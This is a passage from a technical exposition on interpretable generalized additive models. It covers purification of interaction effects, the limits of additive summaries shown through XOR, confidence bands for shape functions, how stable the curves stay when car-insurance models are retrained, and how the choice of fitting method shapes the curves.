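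Zhang and colleagues applied the repair to a model of all live births in the United States in 2011, with 12 classes: alive, ten specific causes of death, and all other causes. The usual way to draw such a model is to set the curves of one base class, here "alive", to zero. In that display, all 11 curves for death fell as birthweight rose to 3,000 grams, and a medical expert asked why the risk did not differ more by cause. After the repair, the curves differed by cause. The risk from congenital malformations peaked at about 1.5 kilograms, and the risk of dying in an accident was lower for the smallest babies.

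The two displays are consistent, but the expert read the base-class curves as probabilities when they show ratios to survival. The difference between two classes' curves is the same in every version (A always gains 2 on B in the table), so the base-class plot correctly shows how each cause of death changes relative to survival. For the smallest babies, the probability of accidental death can fall while its ratio to survival rises, because the probability of survival falls by a larger proportion.

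The repaired curves match only the average trend, so they can be wrong for individual people. Suppose that a second feature makes class C almost certain for one person in the invented model. Moving the first feature from 0 to 1 then raises that person's probability of B, because B's score rises relative to C's and A is too unlikely to matter. A falling curve for B would be wrong for this person. The problem does not arise with two classes, because the software fixes one of the two scores at zero. With more classes, according to InterpretML's *EBM Internals*, an EBM stores one score per class for every interval of a feature, so different curves can still give the same predictions.

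### Moving effects between curves and heat maps

A GA2M's predictions stay the same if you subtract any function of age from the age curve and add it to the heat map for age and blood pressure. The heat map can include this function because a function of age alone is also a function of age and blood pressure.

This can make one function look like several different ones. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, consider two features coded 0 or 1. "Both are 1" (AND) and "at least one is 1" (OR) look like different kinds of interaction. But let D be +1 when the features differ and −1 when they are equal. Then

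AND = 0.25 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) − 0.25D

OR = 0.75 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) + 0.25D

The single-feature parts, or main effects, are identical. The interactions have the same pattern and size, with opposite signs.

Requiring each term to average zero does not determine how much of a prediction belongs in the curves and how much in the heat map. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ can be read as a slope of 1 for each feature plus an interaction, or, written as (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) − 1, as all interaction. If the features are uncorrelated and average zero, x₁(x₂ − β) averages zero for every β. A modeller can therefore move a slope of any size between the curve for x₁ and the heat map and keep both averages at zero.

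A stricter constraint comes from the functional ANOVA, a decomposition named after the analysis of variance. It requires every row and every column of a heat map to average zero, with each cell weighted by how often its combination of values occurs. The heat map then contains nothing that a single-feature curve could have expressed, and Lengerich and colleagues call what remains a pure interaction. For a function F of two independent features, the parts are

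- f₀ = E[F], the overall average
- f₁(x₁) = E[F | x₁] − f₀, and likewise for x₂
- f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = F − f₀ − f₁ − f₂

where E[F | x₁] is the average of F among cases with that value of x₁.

The constraint still makes sense when features are dependent, but these simple formulas no longer isolate the interaction. Uniqueness also needs a condition on the data. For categorical features, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) shows that uniqueness holds when every combination of categories can occur. For continuous features, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the features range over a box and their joint density stays above some positive minimum and below some maximum.

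Lengerich and colleagues' purification algorithm imposes the constraint on a model that someone has already fitted. It works on any model made of constant steps, including sums of trees:

1. Compute the weighted average of each row of the heat map. Subtract it from the row and add it to the matching point of that feature's curve.
2. Do the same for the columns and the other feature's curve.
3. Repeat until all row and column averages are zero, or close enough.
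4. Centre the curves by moving their averages into the intercept.

If the model has functions of three or more features, the algorithm starts with those and works down to functions of fewer features. Every step adds to one part exactly what it subtracts from another, so no prediction changes.

The AND function with four equally common cells needs only one pass. The row for x₁ = 0 contains 0 and 0, and the row for x₁ = 1 contains 0 and 1, so the row averages are 0 and 0.5. Subtracting them leaves 0 and 0 in the first row and −0.5 and 0.5 in the second. The column averages are then −0.25 and 0.25, and subtracting them leaves 0.25 and −0.25 in the first row and −0.25 and 0.25 in the second. After centring, each feature's curve goes from −0.25 to +0.25, and the intercept is 0.25, as in the formula above. Uneven weights may require more passes, but Lengerich and colleagues proved that the number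 of passes grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

### The product of two features

The weights have a large effect on the answer. AND is the same as the product x₁x₂ when the features are 0 or 1. Suppose that the features are independent and each equals 1 with probability p. The functional ANOVA is then

x₁x₂ = p² + p(x₁ − p) + p(x₂ − p) + (x₁ − p)(x₂ − p)

The slope of each main effect is p, because raising x₁ from 0 to 1 makes a difference only to the people with x₂ = 1. The split of the variance also depends on p:

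| How often each feature is 1 | Slope of each main effect | Variance from main effects | Variance from the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 18% | 82% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 95% | 5% |

The function is the same in all three rows, but a hospital where the features are rare would conclude that the interaction dominates, while one where they are common might consider it too small to plot. Both would be right about their own patients, because a purified curve depends on the population as well as the model. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses the observed data as the population and notes that the decomposition depends on this choice.

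The choice of weights also matters with real data. Lengerich and colleagues compared equal weights for all cells, weights taken from the observed frequencies, and a mixture of the two. They think the weights should follow the true distribution of the features, but with limited data the observed frequencies estimate it only roughly. Equal weights give feature combinations that never occur as much influence as common ones.

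They tried this on boosted trees with up to two features per tree, which do not favor main effects over interactions. When the trees were trained to imitate COMPAS, a commercial risk score for reoffending, many main effects had the opposite sign from those of a GAM. Purification made them much more consistent with the GAM, although their strength still depended on the weights. On California house prices, the heat map for latitude and longitude initially placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification corrected this error.

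GA2Ms are less vulnerable because the usual procedure fits the curves before the heat maps. In a GA2M of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the age curve but considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that took part in many interactions. The shape of that curve near a value of 50 depended on the weights. Purified curves were sometimes more jagged than the originals. Since purification did not change the predictions, the extra jaggedness must have come from the heat maps.

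Spline software can build in a similar constraint from the start. The mgcv package can build interaction terms from centred single-feature functions, so that they exclude the main effects. If the features are independent, this gives the functional ANOVA constraint.

Whether two features interact also depends on the scale. For example, x₁x₂ contains an interaction, but when both features are positive, taking the logarithm removes it, because log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂. Likewise, a GAM that is additive in log-odds generally has interactions in probability. A claim that two features do not interact is therefore incomplete without the link function.

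### A plain GAM when the features interact

A plain GAM has no pairwise interaction terms that could absorb part of a feature's main effect, so centring its curves is enough to make them unique when the features vary freely. If the outcome depends on an interaction, however, these curves can still describe the data poorly.

With independent features and squared error, the best possible curve for x₁ is the average outcome at each value of x₁, minus the overall average. This is the main effect in the functional ANOVA. If y = x₁x₂ and x₂ averages 0.5 in one population and 0.9 in another, a GAM given enough data would learn those averages as its slopes for x₁.

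Exclusive-or (XOR) is the extreme case. The outcome is 1 if exactly one of the two features is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the features are independent and each is 1 half the time. The outcome is then 1 for half of the people with x₁ = 0 (those with x₂ = 1) and half of the people with x₁ = 1 (those with x₂ = 0). The average outcome is 0.5 in both groups, so the curve for x₁ is flat, and so is the curve for x₂. With or without a logit link, the GAM predicts 0.5 for everyone, even though the two features together determine the outcome.

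The flat curves correctly show that the average outcome is the same at both values of each feature, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the features are irrelevant. An analyst who ranked features by the height of their curves would put these two last and might delete them.

Changing the population makes the curves slope, and the direction depends on how the inputs are distributed. If x₂ equals 1 with probability q, the slope for x₁ is 1 − 2q, which is +0.8 when q is 0.1 and −0.8 when q is 0.9. Two studies of the same rule could therefore reach opposite conclusions about x₁.

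An additive model can fit well overall and still have a shape function that slopes the wrong way for some people. Suppose two independent features each equal 1 for 90% of people. The best additive model then explains 78% of the variance in XOR, which many analysts would find respectable. It predicts 0.02 for people with both features and 0.82 for people with exactly one, close to the true values of 0 and 1. But it predicts 1.62 for the 1% with neither feature, when the true value is 0. Its curve for x₁ also slopes downward for everyone, although the true outcome rises with x₁ for the 10% of people with x₂ = 0.

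Adding heat maps lets a GAM represent XOR, but not its extensions to three or more features. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) use a checkerboard in k dimensions, where the outcome alternates between neighbouring cells. With evenly spread data, the function consists of a single interaction among all k features, so a GA2M fitted to a three-dimensional checkerboard would have flat curves and blank heat maps.

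### GAMs as summaries of other models

Researchers also use additive curves to explain models that are not additive, such as neural networks. A GAM's plots accurately describe its own arithmetic, but curves used this way only approximate another model.

*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) compares several ways of making such curves. One is distillation, which trains a GAM to reproduce the network's predictions. Another is partial dependence, which sets one feature to the same value in every row of the data, averages the network's predictions, and repeats this for other values.

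Tan and colleagues tested the methods on a network trained on a known formula with interactions, using independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1. One term was x₁x₂, which averages zero over either feature, so the curves for x₁ and x₂ looked the same as they would have without it. Another was |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄|. Averaged over x₃, it equals 1/(2|x₄| + 1), which appeared as a sharp peak in the curve for x₄ and looked like an effect of x₄ alone. The methods also divided the interactions slightly differently. Tan and colleagues regard all these divisions as valid and see no way to say which is better.

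How much an additive summary loses depends on the data. For three of their datasets, they measured how well each model predicted the actual outcomes:

| Dataset | Neural network | Distilled GAM | Distilled GAM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals (error, lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Loans (error, lower is better) | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 |
| Pneumonia deaths (AUC, higher is better) | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |

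For bicycle rentals, the plain GAM misses a great deal of what the network learned, and adding pair functions recovers much of it. For pneumonia, the GAM loses no accuracy, although two models with the same AUC can still make different predictions for individual patients.

In a small user study of the bicycle model, people generally did better with additive curves than with a decision tree of similar accuracy. For example, 45% of those with five curves ranked all five features correctly, compared with none of those with the tree. One question was how predicted demand at 11 o'clock would change if the temperature rose from 15 to 20 degrees. The additive curves give the same answer for every hour, but the network's answer may well depend on the hour, so someone could read the curves correctly and still be wrong about the network.

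A GAM distilled from another model also inherits that model's errors. In another test, Tan and colleagues used a formula with no interactions. A GAM trained directly on the data had an error of 0.02, while a small neural network and the GAM distilled from it both had an error of 0.46. The distilled GAM's curves were evidence about the network, so reading them as the pattern in the data would have been a mistake.

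Bordt and von Luxburg show that a feature's Shapley value, which SHAP uses to explain single predictions, is the feature's own main effect, plus half of every pair interaction it belongs to, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. A plain GAM has only main effects, so SHAP's usual version recovers its centred shape functions exactly, even when the features are dependent. When Bordt and von Luxburg ran the standard software on a GAM, the values lay almost exactly on its curve.

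If the model has interactions, people with the same value of a feature can have different Shapley values for it, so plotting Shapley values against the feature can give scattered points instead of a line. Balanced XOR has no main effects and an interaction of +0.5 or −0.5. Each feature gets half of the interaction, so among people with x₁ = 1, half have a Shapley value of +0.25 for x₁ and half have −0.25. These two bands show an interaction that is missing from the GAM's flat curve. Averaging the Shapley values at each value of x₁, which is one way to turn them into a global curve, gives a flat curve again.

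A single person's values are less informative. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that these values do not show whether the model used main effects or complicated interactions, and that different functions can produce the same values. A feature can even get a value of zero because its interactions cancel out.

*Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) uses two numbers to measure how much of a model an additive summary captures: the main effects' share of the variance in the model's predictions, and the R² from approximating those predictions with the main effects alone. It computes the main effects as if the features were independent.

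In their work on continuous features, Ferrere and colleagues approximated neural networks and boosted trees with additive summaries on six datasets. On census income, main effects alone reached an R² of 0.91 for the trees and 0.94 for the network. R² was above 0.8 on every dataset, with pair functions included where they used them. These figures suggest that additive summaries often capture most of what a model does. But R² is an average over the data, and in the unbalanced XOR example it was 0.78 even though the slope was in the wrong direction for one person in ten.

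## Whether a shape function survives new training data

Centring and purification give one set of curves for a given prediction function, but training on a new sample of patients would produce a different function. Structural stability is how little the shape functions change when the training data change. Suppose a model's risk curve falls after age 70, but a model trained on a second sample has a curve that rises there. The first model still gives older patients lower scores, but its curve no longer supports the claim that older patients like these are at lower risk.

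*Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) notes that theorists have mostly studied the deletion or resampling of one data point or a small fraction of the data. It also notes that bagging guarantees a form of stability against deleting one point, whatever the underlying algorithm. These are small changes to the training data, whereas someone reading a shape function usually wants to know how an entirely new sample would change it.

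### Stable predictions with unstable curves

Retraining can change a model's shape functions without changing its predictions. Suppose an insurer's model uses a driver's age and years of driving experience, which rise together. After retraining, the age curve is steeper and the experience curve is flatter. For a typical older driver, the age contribution goes up by 0.4 and the experience contribution goes down by 0.4. The driver's score stays the same, but the plots now attribute more of the risk to age and less to experience.

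Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, propose a measure of how far the curves move. Insurance contracts are short, so insurers retrain their models often, and experts may stop trusting a model whose explanation changes with every update. For n policyholders, the Mean Squared Shape function distance is

MSS = Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ [fⱼ,new(xᵢⱼ) − fⱼ,old(xᵢⱼ)]²

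plus the same expression for every pair function. If a term appears in only one of the models, its curve in the other counts as zero. The square root, RMSS, is on the scale of the score. In the example above, if every driver's two contributions moved by 0.4 in opposite directions, the MSS would be 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 and the RMSS about 0.57, although no prediction had changed.

The link with predictions follows from expanding a square. Write dⱼ for the change in one policyholder's contribution from feature j. Leaving the intercept aside, the change in the score is the sum of the d's, so

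average squared change in score = MSS + 2 Σ average(dⱼdₖ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of terms. If the changes in different curves are unrelated, the two measures agree. If they tend to have opposite signs, the second sum is negative and the predictions are steadier than the curves. A very small MSS does guarantee nearly unchanged scores, but steady scores guarantee nothing about the curves.

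The MSS is a sum over terms, so it shows which curves moved. It averages over policyholders, so a swing at a value that hardly anyone has adds little unless it is enormous. The comparison also needs the same conventions in both models, so Côté and Côté keep the same reference category for each categorical feature. Effects that move between a curve and a heat map would count as instability too, unless the modeller purifies both models in the same way.

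### Error bars from repeated fitting

Most analysts have only one dataset, so they have to estimate how much the curves would vary across others. With the bootstrap, they draw cases from their data at random, with replacement, until they have a new dataset of the original size. They refit the model to many such datasets and measure the spread of the curves at each feature value.

EBM software uses a variant that takes less computation. According to InterpretML's *What the FAQ*, the software averages models that are each trained on a random 85% subsample, and the error bars on an EBM's curves are the standard deviation across those models. In a model of census income, the bars become much larger above age 70, where the histogram shows few people.

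These bars are useful for comparing one part of a curve with another, but they are probably too short to show how much the curve would change with a new sample, because any two subsamples share most of their cases. For a simple average, the standard deviation across 85% subsamples is only √(0.15/0.85), or 0.42, of the true standard error, so a bar extending one such standard deviation either side of the estimate would contain the true average about a third of the time. A curve made of boosted trees is more complicated than an average, but the overlap between subsamples shrinks its bars too.

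### Bands from a single fit

With splines, the uncertainty in a shape function can be calculated without refitting the model. The roughness penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior, an assumption made before seeing the data that smooth curves are more likely than wiggly ones. Combining this prior with the data gives a posterior distribution for the weights of the basis functions. The height of the curve at any point is a weighted sum of those functions, so its variance can be calculated from the posterior. The usual 95% band is the height plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations.

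Marra and Wood, in *Coverage properties of confidence intervals for generalized additive model components*, found in simulations that such bands have close to the advertised coverage "across the function". On average over repeated samples, a 95% band contains about 95% of the points on the true curve, though coverage can differ from point to point. SAS's documentation page *Confidence Intervals for Smoothers* warns that the band may include the true value at some points in every sample and miss it at others in most samples, especially where the true curve changes rapidly. A sudden rise in risk at a clinical threshold is one such place, because smoothing flattens the rise in sample after sample.

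A NAM needs some further approximation because its curves depend on the network weights in a complicated way. The original NAM had no built-in measure of uncertainty, so researchers plot the spread across an ensemble of networks. Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, use a Laplace approximation, which works as follows:

1. Give the weights of each feature's network a prior centred on zero, and train the model.
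2. Replace each network with a linear approximation around its trained weights.
3. Use the curvature of the loss to approximate the posterior distribution of the weights by a normal distribution. If small changes in a weight would make the fit much worse, the data determine that weight well.
4. Convert the uncertainty about the weights into a variance for the height of the curve at each feature value.

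Bouchiat and colleagues tried this on 14,960 intensive-care patients. The curves were smoother than those of the ordinary NAM, and the bands widened where there were few patients. The AUC rose from 0.776 to 0.796. In a simulation that included a feature with no effect, the ordinary NAM produced a jumpy curve for that feature, while the new model produced a flat line.

The approximation treats the networks for different features as independent, so each band shows how much one curve could vary if the others stayed fixed. When features are correlated, two curves can change together, and the bands are then too narrow.

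Other methods balance accuracy and computation differently. The R package in *neuralGAM* (2025) switches off random units in the trained networks, recomputes the curves many times and uses their variance to measure uncertainty. *EviNAM* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of each feature's contribution in a single pass and separates noise in the outcome from uncertainty about the curve. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) applies the Laplace approximation only to the last layer of each network and adds the variation between members of an ensemble. Similar-looking bands from different software can therefore measure different things.

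### Single points and whole curves

Most published bands are pointwise, so they apply to one value chosen in advance, such as the contribution of a temperature of 39 °C. Readers often want to know about the entire curve, such as whether it has a peak or ever rises above zero. If 95% intervals at 20 independent points each had correct coverage, all 20 would contain the truth only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Someone who searches the curve for its most surprising stretch is likely to find a point where the interval misses the truth.

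A simultaneous band contains the whole curve with the stated probability. *Longitudinal modeling of age-dependent latent traits* (2021) gives the usual method for splines, which divides the error at each point by its standard deviation, takes the largest ratio along the curve, and finds the value that this maximum exceeds in only 5% of samples. That value replaces 1.96. For 20 independent points it would be about 3.0, making the band about 50% wider. Neighbouring points on a smooth curve have similar errors, so the actual increase depends on how flexible the curve is. *Estimation and inference in generalized additive coefficient models for nonlinear interactions* (2015) derives a band whose extra width grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of spline segments.

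A simultaneous band's coverage level applies to only one curve, so with 20 features and a 95% band for each, one curve on average will leave its band somewhere. Neither kind of band directly gives the uncertainty of fⱼ(b) − fⱼ(a), the difference a reader needs to compare two patients. The errors at a and b may partly cancel or add up, so the software has to compute a separate interval for the difference.

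### Averaging trees to get a theory for EBMs

Spline bands rest on decades of statistical theory, but little theory exists for the distribution of curves made by boosting. Fang and colleagues obtained one by changing the algorithm. An ordinary EBM adds a small multiple λ of each new tree to the curve. Their version takes an average:

new curve = ((b − 1)/b) × old curve + (λ/b) × new tree

Here b is the current round number, so the hundredth tree gets a hundredth of the weight. As the rounds go on, the curves settle instead of continuing to fit noise, and the analyst doesn't have to choose when to stop.

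The averaged curves are too flat. In the simple case where each tree reproduces the current residuals exactly, the average settles where f = λ(y − f), which gives f = λy/(1 + λ), or half the signal when λ = 1. One version of the algorithm corrects for this by multiplying the curves by (1 + λ)/λ. Another version, Algorithm 2, computes the residuals without the feature's own earlier trees, much as backfitting does, and needs no correction.

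Fang and colleagues prove that the averaged curves converge to a kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts from the outcomes of similar cases and penalises complexity. Two patients count as similar on a feature if the trees for that feature often put them in the same leaf. In this limit, the height of a curve at a given value is a weighted sum of the observed outcomes, r₁y₁ + r₂y₂ + … + rₙyₙ. If the noise in each outcome is independent with variance σ², the height has variance σ²(r₁² + … + rₙ²). They also prove that the heights are approximately normal in large samples so, after any correction for flattening, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the height. The calculation uses the EBM's bins instead of the individual cases, so its running time doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

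The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to p n^(−2/3) for p features and n cases, so eight times as much data cuts the squared error to a quarter and halves the width of the intervals. No method can achieve a faster rate for additive models whose curves have limited steepness. The additive form makes this rate faster than the n^(−1/(p+1)) given by the earlier theory of averaged trees, which allowed any interactions. With ten features, halving the squared error at that earlier rate would take 2,048 times as much data, compared with about 2.8 times for the additive model.

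To test the intervals, the researchers simulated 1,000 cases from additive models with known curves and compared Algorithm 2 with an ordinary EBM and 250 bootstrap refits. The intended coverage was 95%:

| Features | Bootstrap EBM: coverage | Interval width | Prediction error | Algorithm 2: coverage | Interval width | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 0.39 | 0.51 | 95% | 2.61 | 0.66 |
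| 10 | 37% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 95% | 3.07 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 45% | 0.68 | 0.56 | 95% | 3.52 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 51% | 0.80 | 0.58 | 95% | 3.90 | 1.00 |

The bootstrap intervals were far too narrow. Algorithm 2 reached the right coverage with intervals about five to seven times as wide, but its predictions were somewhat less accurate than the EBM's in every row.

The coverage in the table is for the model's whole prediction, so it is only indirect evidence about the curves. It is also unclear from the table whether the target was the true average outcome or a single noisy outcome. This matters because bootstrap intervals leave out the noise in single outcomes and would naturally miss many of them. On four real datasets with roughly 100 features each, coverage was again close to 95%, but the true curves are unknown there, so those figures can only refer to observed outcomes. The direct evidence on separate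 curves comes from a simulation with four features, in which Fang and colleagues judged the coverage to be good.

Their paper also gives an interval for the curve that retraining would produce. A confidence interval describes how far the estimate may be from the truth. A second model trained on an independent sample has its own error, so the difference between the two estimates has twice the variance, and an interval for the new estimate has to be √2 times as wide. Without this adjustment, a correct 95% confidence interval would contain the new model's estimate only about 83% of the time. A retrained curve that leaves the old band at a few points is therefore not evidence that anything has changed.

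### What the bands leave out

All these calculations assume that the model has the right form. Fang and colleagues assume that the outcome is a sum of single-feature functions plus noise of constant variance. Their theory covers continuous outcomes, and they leave yes/no outcomes, such as death in hospital, to future work. Where features interact, a narrow band can surround a misleading curve. In the balanced exclusive-or example, the curve would stay flat and more data would only narrow the band around it.

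Bands also leave out errors that every sample would share. In the census data with the inserted ages, for example, every bootstrap sample would contain the same false spike at 38. If hospitals change how they treat a condition, next year's curve may fall outside this year's band, and resampling old records could not reveal why. Many bands are also computed with some choices held fixed, such as the number of bins or the list of interactions, that could change when the model is retrained.

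Beyond the last observation, the width of a shape function's error band depends largely on the fitting method. A spline continues as a straight line whose slope is uncertain, so its band widens with distance. A tree-based curve stays flat there in every refit, so its error bars keep the same length. This constant length results from how trees extrapolate and is not evidence that the model is reliable in that region.

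### Retraining models of car insurance

Côté and Côté measured the effects of retraining using three public car-insurance datasets: a Norwegian one with 183,999 policyholders and four features, a Belgian one with 163,212 and eleven, and a French one with 100,021 and thirteen. On each, they modelled how often policyholders made claims, the average cost of a claim, and the total cost. They trained a model on part of the data, then retrained it after adding new cases. They compared linear models, spline GAMs, EBMs and XGBoost, a boosted-tree method whose many-way interactions rule out an MSS.

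The Belgian results show how far structural stability and predictive stability can diverge. The ranks are averages over the three outcomes, with 1 the best, and the last two columns are for claim frequency:

| Model | Rank for stable curves | Rank for stable predictions | Rank for accuracy | RMSS | Average change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 0.021 | 1.7% |
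| EBM | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.108 | 6.1% |
| Spline GAM | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.159 | 3.2% |
| XGBoost | – | 3.3 | 2.0 | – | 7.5% |

The spline GAM's curves moved more than the EBM's, but its predictions of claim frequency changed only about half as much as the EBM's did. The contrast was more extreme in the French data, where the spline GAM for claim frequency had an RMSS of 4.2, which on a log scale corresponds to a factor of about 64, while its predictions changed by 5.3% on average. Changes that cancel each other can produce such a gap. A few policyholders with unusual values can also produce it, because squaring gives them much more weight in the RMSS than in an average percentage.

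For the Belgian claim-frequency models, the results for individual features suggest that thin data is a main source of instability. Car age contributed by far the most to the spline GAM's MSS, and the old and new curves differed mainly among the oldest cars. In both the spline GAM and the EBM, the latitude curves differed most where there were few policyholders. The curves for policyholder age differed mostly at the two ends of the range. The middle of a curve can therefore be good evidence about the data even when its ends are nearly worthless, and a single stability score for the whole model does not show this difference.

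A linear model can be stable and still wrong, because if the true relationship bends, a straight line will miss it in much the same way in every sample. The line can only tilt, and the dense middle of the data limits how much it moves, even at values that almost nobody has. On the Belgian data, the linear model's curves barely moved, but it had the worst average rank for accuracy. Linear models were not always the most stable, however. On the Norwegian data, where all four features are categories, the EBM's shape functions moved less for all three outcomes.

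Some of the EBM's instability came from choosing new settings and feature pairs during retraining. Between the two Belgian models of claim frequency, automatic tuning raised the maximum number of bins from 32 to 1,024 and the number of leaves per tree from three to four. Many of the pair functions that contributed most to the MSS appeared in only one of the models. Keeping the old settings reduced the RMSS from 0.108 to 0.072, and keeping the old list of pairs as well reduced it to 0.060. The reductions were usually smaller on the other datasets and outcomes. An analyst who wants to know whether new data changed a curve should keep the settings and pairs fixed, because changing them can change the curve too.

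The benchmark was an easy test in two respects. The datasets have no dates, so Côté and Côté simulated the updates by splitting the data at random, and nothing about the drivers or roads changed between the old and new cases. The old training data also made up 70% of the new training data. With this much overlap, the old and new values of a simple average would differ only about 42% as much as they would with separate samples of the same sizes. Curves that moved under these conditions would probably move more between two insurers or two decades.

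### Anchoring a new model to the old one

Insurers can also stabilise a model through sequential modelling, in which the new model starts from the old model's predictions and learns only a correction. Côté and Côté found that this cut the EBM's RMSS by about half or more in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and outcome. The exception was the average cost of a claim in the Norwegian data, where the RMSS rose by less than 5%. Predictions also became steadier, and the deviance, which they used to measure misfit, usually rose by less than 1%.

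They describe this cost as negligible, but 1% is a lot in this setting. Claims are mostly a matter of chance, so even good and bad models have similar deviances. The Belgian figures put the cost in proportion (lower is better):

| Outcome | Linear model | EBM, retrained normally | EBM, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim frequency | 0.5371 | 0.5346 | 0.5352 |
| Average cost of a claim | 2.0530 | 2.0469 | 2.0631 |
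| Total cost | 75.29 | 75.26 | 76.88 |

For claim frequency, anchoring removed about a quarter of the EBM's advantage over the linear model. For the other two outcomes, the anchored EBM was less accurate than the linear model. The French results were better, with the anchored EBM keeping most of its advantage for claim frequency and total cost.

Anchoring can make a curve steadier without making it better evidence about drivers. Suppose the true contribution of a very old car is 0.5, and the old model, which had seen few such cars, put it at 0.9. Normal retraining on all the data gives 0.6, while an anchored model gives 0.75. Anchoring reduces the change from the old model from 0.3 to 0.15, but it increases the error from 0.1 to 0.25. If the old model had been right and the new cases misleading, anchoring would have reduced the error. A reader can't tell which of these happened from a small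 change between the two curves.

Normal retraining has an advantage here because it already uses all the old cases. Anchoring to a model trained on those cases gives them extra influence without adding information. If the insurer has lost or deleted the old records, however, the old model preserves information that the new data lack.

Linear models help explain why anchoring keeps curves stable. Côté and Côté show that an anchored linear model makes the same predictions as one retrained normally, because the correction makes up the whole difference between the old slopes and the ones normal retraining would have found. An EBM learns in small steps and stops early, so it presumably makes up only part of the difference. If so, the anchored curve is steadier because the model has learned less from the new cases. The model would also be slower to follow real changes, such as safer cars or a new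 speed limit, and randomly split data cannot reveal this delay.

Anchoring also makes agreement between curves weaker evidence that a feature is real. Two models trained separately on separate samples could have disagreed, so a bump that appears in both is probably not an accident of sampling. An anchored model inherits the old bump and keeps it unless the new data remove it. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) makes the general point that stability is typically not the only thing that matters, and in the extreme case, a model that ignores its data never changes at all. An insurer may still have good reasons to anchor, since customers dislike erratic premiums and experts have to explain them. But to find out whether a bump is real, the insurer would do better to fit a second model to the new cases alone, with the same settings and no anchor, and see whether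 the bump reappears.

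## How the fitting method changes the shape functions

A bump in a shape function may come from the fitting method even if it reappears in a model fitted to entirely new cases, because a method that tends to create such bumps will do so in sample after sample. A method's inductive bias is its tendency to produce some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Every method needs one, because a finite sample does not determine how a curve runs between the observed values or which small wiggles are noise.

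The inductive bias of a GAM depends on how the method builds its curves:

- The curvature penalty in a spline GAM makes a sudden jump enormously expensive, so the spline replaces it with a slope.
- A fused lasso additive model (FLAM) gives every distinct value of a feature its own height and penalises the absolute differences between neighbouring heights. A climb of 2 costs the same in one jump as in twenty small steps. A dip costs twice its depth, because the curve has to go down and come back up, so FLAM tends to flatten small dips.
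- Boosted trees turn a smooth slope into a staircase, and they can add a narrow dip wherever a few splits reduce the error.
- A NAM's preferences depend partly on the function inside each unit of its networks. The original NAM offered exponential units that can fit even random yes/no noise, but Zhang and colleagues report that standard units seem to work better in practice.

Data fidelity is how closely the fitted shape functions match the patterns that generated the data. These patterns include the habits of whoever kept the records, so a curve can accurately reflect hospital data and still mislead a reader about biology.

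### Why test accuracy does not measure fidelity

Researchers usually compare GAMs for yes/no outcomes by their AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient who died, above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling the height of every curve leaves it unchanged, even though a contribution that doubled the odds now quadruples them.

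Log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened, would reveal the doubled curves. But it is an average over all cases, so a large error that affects few people barely changes it. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a blood-pressure reading at which the true risk is 50%, but the model predicts 12%. The average log loss rises by about 0.0004. If the model's loss is 0.3, that is a change of about 0.15%, which is too small to detect reliably with a test set of a few thousand patients.

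Two methods can also reach the same accuracy by making different kinds of error. A curve's expected squared error at a point is its squared bias plus its variance, where bias is the gap between the truth and the average of the curves fitted to many samples. One method might have no bias and a variance of 0.04, while a smoother one has a squared bias of 0.03 and a variance of 0.01. Both have an expected squared error of 0.04, but the smoother method's curves are off by an average of 0.17 in one direction.

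### Four equally accurate methods

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of fitting method matters, using ten datasets of 457 to 284,807 cases that covered income, fraud, reoffending and several medical outcomes. They tuned each method separately and trained it on five random splits of the data.

Four kinds of GAM had almost the same average AUC: 86.6% for EBMs and for boosted stumps (trees with a single split, fitted with XGBoost), 86.5% for spline GAMs and 86.4% for FLAM. Logistic regression averaged 85.3%. Boosted trees that could use interactions also averaged 86.6%, so the additive form lowered AUC little. On a single dataset, one method's AUC often varied more between data splits than the four GAM averages differed from each other.

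On the COMPAS data, which record whether 6,172 defendants in Florida reoffended, FLAM and the spline GAM had nearly equal AUCs of 74.2% and 74.3%. But FLAM's curve for length of stay was flat, while the spline's rose steeply. An analyst with only one of these models would conclude that length of stay is either irrelevant or a major risk factor, depending on the model. Chang and colleagues cite this plot as an example of splines extrapolating too confidently where there are few cases, so the curves may differ mainly for a small number of long stays.

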